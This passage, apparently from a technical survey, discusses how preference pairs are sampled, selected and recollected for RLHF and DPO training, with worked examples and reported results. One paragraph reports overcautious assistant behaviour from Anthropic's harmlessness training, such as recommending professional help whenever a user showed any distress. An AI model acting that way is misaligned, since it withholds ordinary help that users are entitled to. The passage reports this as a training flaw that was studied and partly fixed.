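Neither version can select a response that the sampler did not produce. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, note that best-of-$N$ responses have a KL divergence of at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$ from the model that generated them. For eight responses this bound is 1.2, far below the divergence of 18 in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project. Selection makes better use of what the policy already writes, but it reaches new kinds of response only slowly, as the policy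 changes.

### Pairing the current policy with the reference model

Xiong and colleagues suggest drawing the two responses in each pair from different samplers. One is the current best policy, which should perform well. The other can perform badly, because its only purpose is to make the comparison useful.

Xiong and colleagues' simplest choice for the second sampler is the reference model. The policy's shortfall depends on how well the labels measure the average difference in features between the ideal policy's responses and the reference model's. As the current policy approaches the ideal one, pairs with one response from the current policy and one from the reference model measure exactly that difference. The guarantee still needs an existing dataset with reasonable coverage, because this sampling rule does not include deliberate exploration. Xiong and colleagues consider the requirement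 realistic for large projects and point to Llama 2, whose developers started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected 1.4 million more.

If no such dataset exists, the second sampler should look for pairs about which the labels say little. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be the list of features of response $y$, and let $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ be the sum of $gg^{\top}$ over all the pairs labelled so far, plus a small constant term. The uncertainty about a new pair is

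$$\sqrt{\,g^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}\,g\,}, \qquad g = \phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2).$$

Uncertainty about a pair is large when earlier pairs seldom differed in the same way. The second sampler maximizes this uncertainty relative to the current policy, but may move away from that policy only as far as the expected information justifies. With $d$ features, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels are then enough to bring at least one of the policies within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, regardless of the initial data. The bound also grows as preferences become more lopsided.

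This uncertainty has no exact formula for a neural network, so developers use substitutes. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic's early work on Claude compared models from different stages of training, and the Llama 2 team also varied the sampling temperature.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie et al., 2024) argues that passive sampling can fail without deliberate search. In its example, as Kim and colleagues describe it, there are only two possible responses, and the starting model is so skewed that it is unlikely to produce the better one even once. The number of samples needed grows exponentially as β shrinks. If the better response starts with a probability of one in a million, the current policy and the reference model each produce it about once in a million draws, and until one of them does, no label can train the policy to produce it more often. Xie and colleagues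 still pair responses from the current policy with responses from the reference model, but they add an optimistic term to the DPO loss, which favours responses that might still turn out to be good. This makes use of a policy's tendency to overrate unseen answers, which the previous section treated as a danger. The policy will produce an answer it overrates, and people can then correct the score, provided that labelling continues.

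### Tilting the samplers up and down

Another family of rules starts from a simple identity. If the reward gap is $\Delta$, then

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} = 2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}.$$

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, speed up DPO by sampling each pair of answers in proportion to $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. Each training step corrects an error in the implied reward gap roughly in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so an error on a gap of 3 gets less than a fifth of the correction that the same error gets on a gap near zero. Sampling the pairs with larger gaps more often cancels this difference.

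The identity shows how to do so. Some of the pairs come from a uniform sampler, which supplies the constant 2. The others come from a sampler that draws one response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$ and the other with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$. Their joint probability is proportional to $e^{\Delta}$ in one order and $e^{-\Delta}$ in the other. With the right mixture and step size, a single step removes the main part of every error and leaves only a remainder on the order of the error's square.

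The true reward is unknown, so the practical rule uses the policy's implied reward for the tilt. Shi and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the largest error in any reward gap is at most $0.588^{T}$ with uniform sampling and $0.611^{2^{T}-1}$ with the tilted mixture. After five steps the bounds are 0.07 and about 0.0000002, and uniform sampling would need 29 steps to reach the smaller bound.

These rates are little help in estimating how many labels a project needs. They assume exact gradients (equivalent to unlimited labels), a separate parameter for every response, and rewards between 0 and 1. With rewards in that range, $1/(p(1-p))$ varies only from 4 to 5.1, so the mixture barely changes which pairs people see. With noisy gradients, the error is guaranteed to fall to about 14 times the noise level.

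For language models, uniform sampling would produce gibberish, so Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with the current policy. Some pairs consist of two ordinary samples from the policy. In the rest, the two responses come from distributions proportional to

$$\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}.$$

The first exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the second goes halfway back to the reference model. Combining the two models' scores for each next token approximates both. Pairing the current policy with the reference model is a special case that tilts the midpoint $\sqrt{\pi_\theta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ by the same factor in each direction.

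Feng and colleagues arrive at nearly the same rule from a different goal. They want a step on the DPO loss to point in the direction that most improves the true objective, reward minus KL penalty. Ordinary sampling from the current policy doesn't achieve this, because the loss contains differences between win probabilities while the objective contains differences between rewards. Their tilted samplers are

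$$\pi^{+} \propto \pi_\theta^{\,1+\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\beta}, \qquad \pi^{-} \propto \pi_\theta^{\,1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta}.$$

The exact rule mixes tilted and untilted pairs in a proportion that nobody can compute for a language model. PILAF, the practical version, uses each kind half the time. β directly sets the strength of the tilt, so developers have no extra parameter to tune.

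The three-answer example shows how these rules divide the labels at β = 0.5. The middle column uses the mistaken policy from the previous section, which scores the bad answer +5 and produces it 57 percent of the time. The right column uses the ideal policy.

| Pairing rule | Mistaken policy: pairs in 1,000 that compare the bad answer with another | Ideal policy: pairs in 1,000 with two good answers |
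|---|---|---|
| Two from the reference model | 0.2 | 10 |
| Two from the current policy | 489 | 203 |
| Current policy and reference model | 573 | 45 |
| PILAF | 734 | 182 |

Any rule that samples the current policy exposes the mistake almost at once. Drawing both responses from that policy wastes a third of the labels on comparing the bad answer with itself, and drawing one from the reference model avoids this. But once the policy is right, the reference model is a poor source of good answers, so labelers compare two good answers much less often. PILAF does well on both counts here because its downward tilt moves away from what the policy overrates without returning fully to the reference model.

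### How the pairing rules compare in training

Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B, which they first fine-tuned on the preferred responses from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. A large reward model supplied all the labels instead of people and also measured the final reward. In the iterative setting, each round samples and labels responses to all the prompts before training begins. The policy equals the reference model in the first round, which makes PILAF identical to ordinary sampling, so the comparison covers only the second round. In the online setting, every training step uses new pairs. The best-against-worst rule paired the responses with the highest and lowest implied reward out of eight, and the method that pairs with the reference model also used Xie and colleagues' optimistic loss.

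| Pairing rule | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Iterative: objective | Online: reward | Online: KL | Online: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best against worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| Current policy and reference model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.07 |
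| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

The objective is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence. (The paper reports −8.96 for the third rule in the online setting, but the reward and divergence it reports give −8.07.) PILAF had the best objective in both settings. Pairing with the reference model kept the iterative policy closest to its starting point but gave the lowest reward in both settings, as one would expect if few of its labels compared good answers with each other.

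In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40 percent less training. The paper's introduction reports a saving of over 40 percent in labelling and computing costs. The labelling saving is more certain, because a PILAF pair takes three model passes on average, compared with two for an ordinary pair. If generating responses were the main expense, 40 percent fewer pairs would reduce that expense by only about 10 percent.

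Another test started from a policy that had overfitted to a fixed dataset. With ordinary sampling, the KL divergence rose quickly while the reward levelled off. With PILAF, the divergence fluctuated at first but ended much lower, and the final reward was higher. Comparing the policy's most likely responses with other responses should matter most when the policy has overfitted.

Shi and colleagues ran three rounds of training on each of two datasets, again with a reward model as both labeler and judge. On safety prompts, their mixture beat the reference model 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for pairing the current policy with the reference model, 78.3 percent for two samples from the current policy, and 73.3 percent for ordinary DPO. Most of the paper's headline gain of 7.4 points over ordinary DPO therefore comes from sampling the current policy at all, and the tilt adds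 the remaining 2.4 points.

On general prompts, the tilt added 0.9 points, less than the variation between training runs. Pairing with the reference model scored higher on these prompts than the mixture after the second round (80.3 percent against 77.7 percent), but lower after the third. This fits the example, since contrast with the reference model is most useful early on, and comparisons among good answers become more valuable as the policy improves.

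### Spreading labels by feature direction

The rules so far sample more of the responses to which the current policy gives high probability. An alternative is a G-optimal design, which chooses pairs in advance to minimize the largest prediction variance over all possible inputs, so that no response's score is left very uncertain. By a classical theorem, the smallest possible value of this maximum with $d$ features is exactly $d$, before dividing by the number of labels.

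Kim and colleagues adapt this idea to preferences, where only differences between responses to the same prompt count. For each prompt, their method finds the distribution over responses that minimizes the maximum variance, measuring features relative to that distribution's average. It then solves a second design problem to decide how often to use each prompt. The combined design keeps the maximum variance below $d^2$. In each of two rounds of DPO, half the data comes from the current policy and half from the design.

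If the three answers share no features, the variance for an answer that the sampler produces with probability $q$ is $1/q - 1$. When the reference model is the sampler, the variance is 0.11 for the ordinary answer, 9 for the good one and 9,999 for the bad one. The optimal design samples each answer a third of the time, which makes all three variances 2, the number of independent differences among three answers. Mixing the design with the reference model in equal parts gives the bad answer a variance of 5.

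After two rounds with on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, the method's error is at most $\varepsilon$, where $R$ limits the size of the feature weights. The starting model's coverage does not appear in this bound. Xiong and colleagues' uncertainty-seeking sampler has a similar guarantee, but it takes about $d$ rounds and has to be recomputed after each one.

The design requires developers to solve a separate problem for every prompt, over every possible response, using features known in advance. Nobody can list the possible responses to an open-ended prompt, so developers would have to apply the design to a limited pool of candidates. The design also uses labels to measure exactly how bad the bad answers are, because it aims for equal precision everywhere. In the example, one in six of the responses that people see in the first round would be the bad answer, far more than the few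 comparisons developers need to avoid overrating it.

Each kind of answer that the policy might drift towards therefore needs only a few labels, and the rest of the budget can go to comparisons among good answers. However, it is hard to know which kinds of answer the policy might drift towards before it produces them.

### Active selection against random choice

Active selection means generating many candidate pairs and labeling only those that look most informative. Its results have been mixed, and Christiano and colleagues' early version sometimes did worse than choosing pairs at random. The most direct recent test on language models is *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

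They ran online DPO on four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with 10,000 examples each for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. One selector chose pairs at random. The other first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Both had the same number of labels and 625 training steps. The labels came from one of several automatic judges, which also measured how often the trained model beat its starting point. They ran every combination three times, and the table summarizes the average win rates from the 27 comparisons.

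| Judge | Comparisons | Random selection ahead | Average lead of random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 7.6 points |
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 9 | 7 | 4.5 points |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 9 | 4 | −0.5 points |
| Beaver, a safety reward model | 3 | 0 | −7.5 points |

Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six with the most capable judges, and active selection had it in the other ten. Active selection led by 3 points or less in five of those ten. In the other five, the random runs varied widely, usually because some had collapsed. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and the DeBERTa judge, for example, random selection averaged 79 percent with a standard deviation of 32 points, while active selection averaged 97 percent with almost no variation.

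Active selection doesn't reliably make fragile training runs more stable, though Oh and colleagues suggest it may help. On general instructions with the same weak judge, the actively selected runs of Llama-3.2-3B collapsed, averaging 44 percent against 81 percent for random selection.

Win rates from the weaker judges are also poor evidence of quality. In one Gemma run labelled by the Beaver model, all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, yet the win rate was above 70 percent. The team therefore also measured accuracy on standard benchmarks. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, active selection preserved accuracy slightly better on all three models, despite its lower win rates.

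Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with active selection as without it (181 seconds versus 9). That makes active selection too slow when a fast automatic judge supplies the labels. When people supply them, a few extra minutes of computing per batch may matter little, and the stronger objection is that active selection has no consistent benefit.

The experiment tests only one selection rule, a debatable one that chooses the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward, which are those the policy ranks with the most confidence. This rule can expose an overrated answer, like the mistaken score in the first table, but it passes over pairs whose ranking is uncertain. The result therefore isn't direct evidence against uncertainty-seeking designs or tilted samplers. However, Oh and colleagues' explanation for the result would apply more widely, because they think that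 random pairs from the current policy are already varied and relevant, which leaves a selector little to improve.

### Large gaps, small gaps and good winners

Related studies examine which already labeled pairs are worth training on. Selecting among these pairs saves training time rather than labels, but the findings can also inform which pairs to collect.

DPO seems to work better on pairs with large reward gaps. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, divided the UltraFeedback dataset into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings, and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. Groups with wider gaps produced higher win rates on AlpacaEval. Small gaps are common in the dataset, where about half the pairs differ by less than one rating point.

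This is consistent with the principle that close comparisons carry the most information, because that principle assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the labels in these datasets do not. Under Bradley–Terry, evenly matched responses win about equally often, so the trained model learns that the gap is small. In these datasets, a scorer rates each response and the higher rating always wins. DPO then pushes the two responses apart however small the difference was, and when the ratings are nearly equal, chance may decide the winner. Close pairs may also contain near-copies, for which $g$ is small.

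Pang and colleagues first trained with DPO on the pairs with wider rating gaps, then used the winning responses from the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This worked better than leaving the close pairs out. When two responses are about equally good, the model can learn from the winner as an example even if the comparison is unreliable.

The gap in the scorer's reward is only half of the picture, because the policy may have learned it already. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, therefore subtract one gap from the other:

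$$M = |r(y_w)-r(y_l)| - |\hat r_\theta(y_w)-\hat r_\theta(y_l)|.$$

Here $r$ is an external reward model's score and $\hat r_\theta$ is the policy's implicit reward. A pair ranks highly if its two responses differ greatly in $r$ but little in $\hat r_\theta$. Training on the top 40 percent of pairs by this measure beat training on a random 40 percent by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B on length-adjusted AlpacaEval. Selecting by either difference alone also helped, but less.

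The absolute values guard against wrong labels. In one of the team's examples, the reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2 points while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. Without the absolute values, this pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the average. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of 1.3.

The same safeguard can discard the labels that matter most for coverage. Suppose the policy overrates the bad answer at +5, and the data contain a correct label preferring the ordinary answer, which the reward model scores at 0 against −3 for the bad one. The reward model's gap is 3 and the policy's is 5, so $M$ is −2 and selection drops the pair. Without the absolute values, the pair would score 8 and rank near the top. Huang and colleagues prove that always training on the pair with the largest error reaches a given accuracy in less than half as many steps as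 uniform sampling, but their proof uses a measure that would keep this pair. When the policy and the label disagree strongly, either may be wrong, and the best selection rule depends on which error is more common.

A pair's usefulness also depends on the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured each pair's influence by how closely the training step it produces matches the step that would most improve performance on a validation set. They split the pairs into thirds by influence and trained two small models further on each third. Low-influence pairs made the models worse on test data, medium-influence pairs gave steady improvement, and high-influence pairs helped at first but led to overfitting. Some pairs that helped one model harmed the other, so a dataset filtered for one model may suit another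 less well.

Computing exact influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours even for a 1-billion-parameter model. A substitute based on the policy's implied gap and the difference in loss between two models took five minutes. Zhang and colleagues report that selecting pairs with the substitute raised win rates by 13.58 percent on average over training on the full data, using 50 to 64 percent of the pairs.

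Pan and colleagues, in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses matters less than the quality of the chosen response. They found that better chosen responses consistently improved DPO, while the quality of rejected responses had a limited effect. They attribute the benefit of wide gaps mainly to the better chosen responses that tend to come with them. This would help explain why best-of-$N$ selection works, and why Pang and colleagues could learn from chosen responses alone.

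This is a good argument for spending most labels on good answers, but it concerns average performance, which rare failures barely affect. In the three-answer example, a thousand pairs in which a good answer beats an ordinary one would contain no evidence about the bad answer.

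## Collecting new pairs as the model changes

After each round of training, developers can sample two responses per prompt from the current policy, have people label these pairs, and train again on the old and new pairs together. The first round uses pairs from the reference model, but from the second round on, the new labels cover responses that training has made common, including any that the reward model overrates.

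### A second round for the three answers

In the three-answer example, suppose the reward model scores the bad answer +5 instead of −3. At β = 0.5, the resulting policy gives the bad answer 57 percent of the time, the ordinary answer 23 percent, and the good answer 19 percent. If developers draw 1,000 pairs from this policy, about 82 percent contain the bad answer. Of these, 489 pairs compare it with a different answer, and the rest compare it with itself.

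| Comparison | Pairs in 1,000 | Bad answer's wins, as the old score predicts | Bad answer's wins when people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad and ordinary | 269 | 267 | 13 |
| Bad and good | 220 | 216 | 4 |

With the other two scores held fixed, these labels determine the bad answer's score with a standard error of about 0.25 points. Developers can manage with far fewer labels, because the bad answer's share drops under 1 percent once its score falls below about 2.5. A batch of 20 pairs, about ten of which would compare the bad answer with another answer, would usually bring the score that low.

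With all three scores correct, the policy gives the good answer 45 percent of the time and the bad one about once in 6.6 million responses. In a third batch of 1,000 pairs, about 495 would compare an ordinary answer with a good one and 203 would contain two good answers. This shift required no planning because the pairs were sampled from the current policy. When the policy mistakenly favored the bad answer, the labels corrected that, and later labels went to comparisons among ordinary and good answers.

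However, developers have to keep the old pairs, because the third batch has only a 0.03 percent chance of containing the bad answer. A reward model trained from scratch on that batch alone could overrate the answer again. The loop is also unlikely to correct the reward model when it underrates a rare but excellent answer, because the policy then seldom produces that answer.

### Fresh labels and recycled scores

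All of this depends on who labels the new pairs. If developers saved money by using the old reward model, it would mark the bad answer as the winner in about 483 of the 489 comparisons. Further training would preserve the mistake because every label, even on new samples, would follow from scores that the reward model learned from the original pairs.

Many papers nevertheless call this procedure online, because the policy generates new responses during training. PPO with a fixed reward model works this way, as does the online side of several experiments described below. These experiments can show whether fresh samples help a policy make better use of old labels, but not what fresh labels add.

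A language model can also label the new pairs. Guo and colleagues introduced this approach for DPO in 2024 as online AI feedback, and Kim and colleagues analyse the same basic loop, in which an annotator labels each new batch from the updated policy. A general-purpose model that did not learn its preferences from the project's own pairs can identify a bad answer that those pairs never contained, so its labels can correct the reward model's errors. But training then converges to the annotator's preferences, and Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one annotator's signals can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour. Studies of repeated rounds, such as *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), can use a gold reward model in place of the annotator.

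### Repeated collection with human labelers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected new human comparisons as its models changed. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two responses at each turn. Roughly once a week, the team trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers talk to it, mixed the new comparisons with the existing ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. The team called this "online" but noted that the term usually means updating one model continuously, while it trained a new model in each round.

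The team did this because its reward models were less reliable at high scores. It had split its data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one while scoring it with the other. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. The team attributed such failures to a lack of comparisons between high-scoring responses, the kind a trained policy would produce.

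RLHF also makes a policy's output less varied, which would make the new data less varied too. The team therefore deployed several snapshots from different points in training and different rounds at the same time. Comparing the snapshots also showed how the models were performing.

The final reward model predicted people's choices correctly 74 percent of the time on the original data, 70 percent on best-of-$N$ samples and 67 percent on samples from the RLHF policies. So the answers in the newer pairs were harder to tell apart, as one would expect if more of those pairs compared two good answers.

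Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but these had about 20 percent more data and better training settings than the earlier ones. The team therefore ran a controlled comparison for helpfulness, using identical settings for two policies. They trained one on about 44,000 of the original comparisons and the other on a dataset of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the original data, the best-of-$N$ samples and the RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

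This is good evidence that which responses are labeled matters, as well as how many labels there are, and all the labels came from people. It does not isolate the effect of on-policy sampling, because a third of the mixture was best-of-$N$ data. None of the data was strictly on-policy either, since the team trained both policies on fixed datasets that other models had generated. The mixture's advantage was that its responses were closer to those a well-trained policy would write.

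In the same project, the harmlessness data covered bad answers thoroughly but contained little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like. The team had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the *more harmful* of two responses, so each conversation moved towards worse behaviour. Policies trained on this data earned high harmlessness scores by being overly cautious, such as by recommending professional help whenever a user expressed any distress. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response in future.

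Meta's Llama 2 project also collected human labels in rounds. According to Xiong and colleagues, both projects typically worked on a weekly cycle, and Llama 2's developers kept their initial open-source comparisons in the training mixture throughout. Both reported large gains from repeated collection, but *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that their data, models and training details are not fully public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from new samples, more labels or other improvements.

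The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* remarks that production systems rarely stop at one pass. This supports the claim that the loop is common in more recent practice, but it doesn't show how much the loop adds.

### Why each round can make the next one easier

Kim and colleagues explain mathematically why the loop can need far fewer labels than a fixed dataset. They assume that the ideal policy has the form

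$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features and $\theta$ is a list of weights to learn. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, and the ideal weights $\theta^*$ lie within a distance $R$ of it. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient for the ideal policy among samplers whose weights lie within a distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It measures coverage by the variance of features, as described earlier, and approaches 1 as the sampler approaches the ideal policy.

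Their lower bound applies to every method that learns from $n$ pairs sampled from the starting model, including DPO, reward modelling and any form of pessimism. There are problems on which the expected error in the weights is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,C(R)}{n}}.$$

In these problems the starting model heavily favours some responses over others, while the ideal policy is nearly uniform. However well a learning algorithm uses its data, it needs many samples before the rare responses appear. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many labels, and the rare responses are just as rare in the additional data.

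On-policy DPO does better because its coverage improves. In each round, the algorithm draws $n$ pairs from the current policy, gets labels that follow the true preferences, and fits the DPO loss to the new batch. If the error before a round is at most $r_k$, then with high probability the error after it is at most $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

and $A$ stands for the remaining factors. A smaller error gives better coverage, which makes the next error smaller still. To see how quickly this can work, set $A$ to 1, start with an error of 4, and use the general upper bound $C(r) = e^{2r}$. With 3,000 pairs per round, the bounds are as follows.

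| Round | Error before the round | Coverage coefficient | Error after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2,981 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.3 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 1.1 | 0.019 |

Using all 9,000 labels on pairs from the starting model would give a bound of 0.58, about 30 times as large. The third round adds little because coverage is already close to perfect and only the number of labels limits accuracy. Each round also needs enough pairs. With 100 per round, the bound after the first round would be 5.5, above the starting error of 4, so it would not guarantee any improvement.

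The theorem makes this precise. Once the batch size passes a threshold proportional to $C(R)$, the error falls by at least a constant factor in every round, until it reaches a floor that depends on the batch size. When rewards are bounded, the numbers of labels needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ are of order

$$\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ with a fixed sampler,}\qquad \max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big\} \;\text{ with on-policy DPO,}$$

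apart from logarithmic factors in the second expression. With $C(R)$ = 10,000, $R$ = 5 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, these come to 1 million and about 39,000. The starting model's poor coverage still determines the cost of the first batch, but it no longer multiplies the cost of precision. Under a stronger assumption about how fast coverage improves, Kim and colleagues show that developers can save more by using large batches at the start and end and smaller ones in between.

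How far this carries over to real training depends on whether its assumptions hold. The labels must be exact draws from a Bradley–Terry model, the features must be known, and the policy class must contain the ideal policy. Coverage must also improve smoothly as the error falls, which Kim and colleagues consider a weak requirement.

The most restrictive assumption is that the ideal policy's responses vary by at least some amount $\lambda$ in every feature direction. The factor $A$ grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, the ideal policy gives the bad answer so rarely that λ is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which multiplies the required batch size by more than four million. Yet a few labels were enough to correct the policy. The required batch is so large because the theorem measures the error in every weight, including exactly how bad the bad answer is, and because the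 algorithm fits each new batch without the old pairs. A developer who keeps the old pairs and only wants a good policy needs far fewer labels.

The experiments are consistent with the theory's direction but do not test its rates. For summarization, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on-policy for five rounds. In each round, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled two new responses per prompt. The baseline model was trained with DPO for five passes over the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy model improved quickly, while the baseline levelled off early and began to decline after its first pass. However, the on-policy model received five times as many labels, so the comparison shows that new pairs are better than repeated ones, but not that they are better than the same number of additional pairs from the reference model.

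Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0 percent on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. Three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3 percent. With on-policy DPO, it reached 39.8 percent after one round, 43.2 after two and 45.4 after three. The offline model scored slightly higher than the on-policy model on benchmarks for scientific reasoning and truthfulness.

Kim and colleagues also found a problem with methods that measure each round's KL penalty from the previous policy instead of the original reference model. If every round reaches its optimum, $K$ rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty weight of β/K, so five rounds at β = 0.5 are equivalent to one at 0.1. As the number of rounds grows, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring response alone. In their chat experiment, one such method peaked at 43.8 percent in the third round and fell to 42.9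 by the fifth, when a corrected version was at 44.1 and still rising. The differences are small, but they follow the predicted pattern.

### Online training without new labels

In a controlled test at Google DeepMind, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined fresh samples without fresh labels (*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*). They used four public datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model relabelled each dataset and later served as the judge. The policies were 770-million-parameter T5X models.

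The offline policies were trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, the team used the same pairs to train a proxy preference model with 770 million parameters, which then labelled new samples from the policy at every step. Both methods started from the same gold labels and used the same loss, IPO, a close relative of DPO, so any advantage for online training had to come from the sampling or the proxy model.

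Online training outperformed offline training on all four datasets. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best win rates were also higher. The gap was widest for summarization and helpfulness. The team tried many settings for the offline policies and only one for the online policies, so poor tuning of the offline baseline doesn't explain the result. Both kinds of training eventually led to overoptimization.

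The team then tested whether the online policy did better simply because it trained on a wider range of responses. It saved every pair from an online run, with its proxy label, as a fixed dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Shuffling them keeps the coverage the same, but the policy no longer trains on each pair at the point when it would have produced it. On three of the datasets, the shuffled pairs closed little of the gap between offline and online training, but on Chat Arena they brought offline performance close to online.

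Shuffling changes the path that training takes but not the minimum of the total loss, because the pairs and their labels stay the same. Pairs from late in the run compare responses that the starting policy would hardly ever write, and pairs from early in the run correct habits that a later policy may have lost. The result is therefore evidence about optimization. It does not contradict theorems about how well the data determine the best policy, because those theorems assume that training finds the minimum.

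Shuffling the order slightly didn't hurt performance, but shuffling it more did. This is encouraging for projects that collect labels in batches, because they don't have to sample new pairs after every update.

The team also tried training offline on better responses. They varied the sources of the two responses in each pair and had the gold model label the pairs.

| Source of the two responses | Result of offline training |
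|---|---|
| The original dataset, whose responses the starting model had trained on | Among the best |
| Starting model and an online policy after 800 steps | Similar, better or worse depending on the dataset |
| Online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps | Poor |
| Two from the online policy after 4,000 steps | Poor, only slightly better than the starting model |

Pairs from the strongest policy were a bad choice, even with gold labels. Tang and colleagues conclude that at least one response should come from near the starting model. The three-answer example suggests one reason. If both answers in every pair are good, the labels show which is better, but not that both are better than the ordinary answers the policy currently gives. The team had fine-tuned its starting model on all the responses in the original dataset, so that dataset is roughly equivalent to pairs sampled from the reference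 model. In this experiment, such pairs were therefore among the best fixed data available, though still worse than online training.

Two further results are more consistent with coverage as an explanation. When the team replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the winner of each pair, shuffled online data did about as well as online training. And as the policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, shuffled data came closer to online training on two of the three datasets tested. Ordinary offline data also came closer, but more slowly. Order may therefore matter partly because of weaknesses in small models and contrastive losses, and all the models in the study are small by 2026 standards.

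### When good responses are rare

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, by Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, examined when fresh samples matter. The team built artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on a response's length. In one, the shortest possible responses were best, but the reference model rarely produced them. In another, the best responses had the average length in the data, about 203 tokens, and the reference model produced them very often.

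The team trained policies with PPO against a reward model learned from fixed preference data. It varied how many samples the policy generated before each set of updates, from 64 to 256, while every update used 64. When the policy generated 64 samples, they all came from its current version, but when it generated 256, some were up to three updates old by the time they were used.

Fresher samples led to faster learning and a higher true reward on the shortest-response task but made no significant difference on the average-length task. The team then made the shortest-response task harder by truncating 95 percent of the responses in the preference data to random, mostly short lengths, so that the data overlapped little with the reference model's responses. This increased the advantage of fresher samples. Two other algorithms showed broadly the same pattern, though some runs were unstable.

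The team also ran a more realistic test with reference-model pairs. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two responses to each prompt, a gold reward model labelled them, and a second reward model learned from the labels. Policies trained on fresher samples again reached higher gold scores. So even when all the labelled pairs come from the reference model, it helps to keep sampling from the policy during training.

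Collecting fresh samples is not always worthwhile. In the shortest-response task, PPO could make eight passes over each batch with almost no drop in performance, because it excludes samples that have become too unlike the current policy. A method that trained only on the best of several samples did better with two passes than with one, but worse with many.

Tajwar and colleagues tested how to use a learned score, not how to collect labels, so their main finding is limited evidence about coverage. When good responses are rare, the policy has to move further from where it started, and fresh samples help it do so. That doesn't show that the score is still accurate for the responses the policy then produces. The paper acknowledges in its conclusion that on-policy training in practice needs preference data with broader coverage than the reference model provides.

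### Is judging easier than writing?

Fresh samples help even when an old reward model labels them, which is puzzling. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes this more puzzling by proving that, under two assumptions, RLHF with a separate reward model has the same solutions as DPO. The proof assumes that the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can represent exactly the same set of reward functions, and that all training reaches its optimum. The result holds for any coverage and any number of labels, however small.

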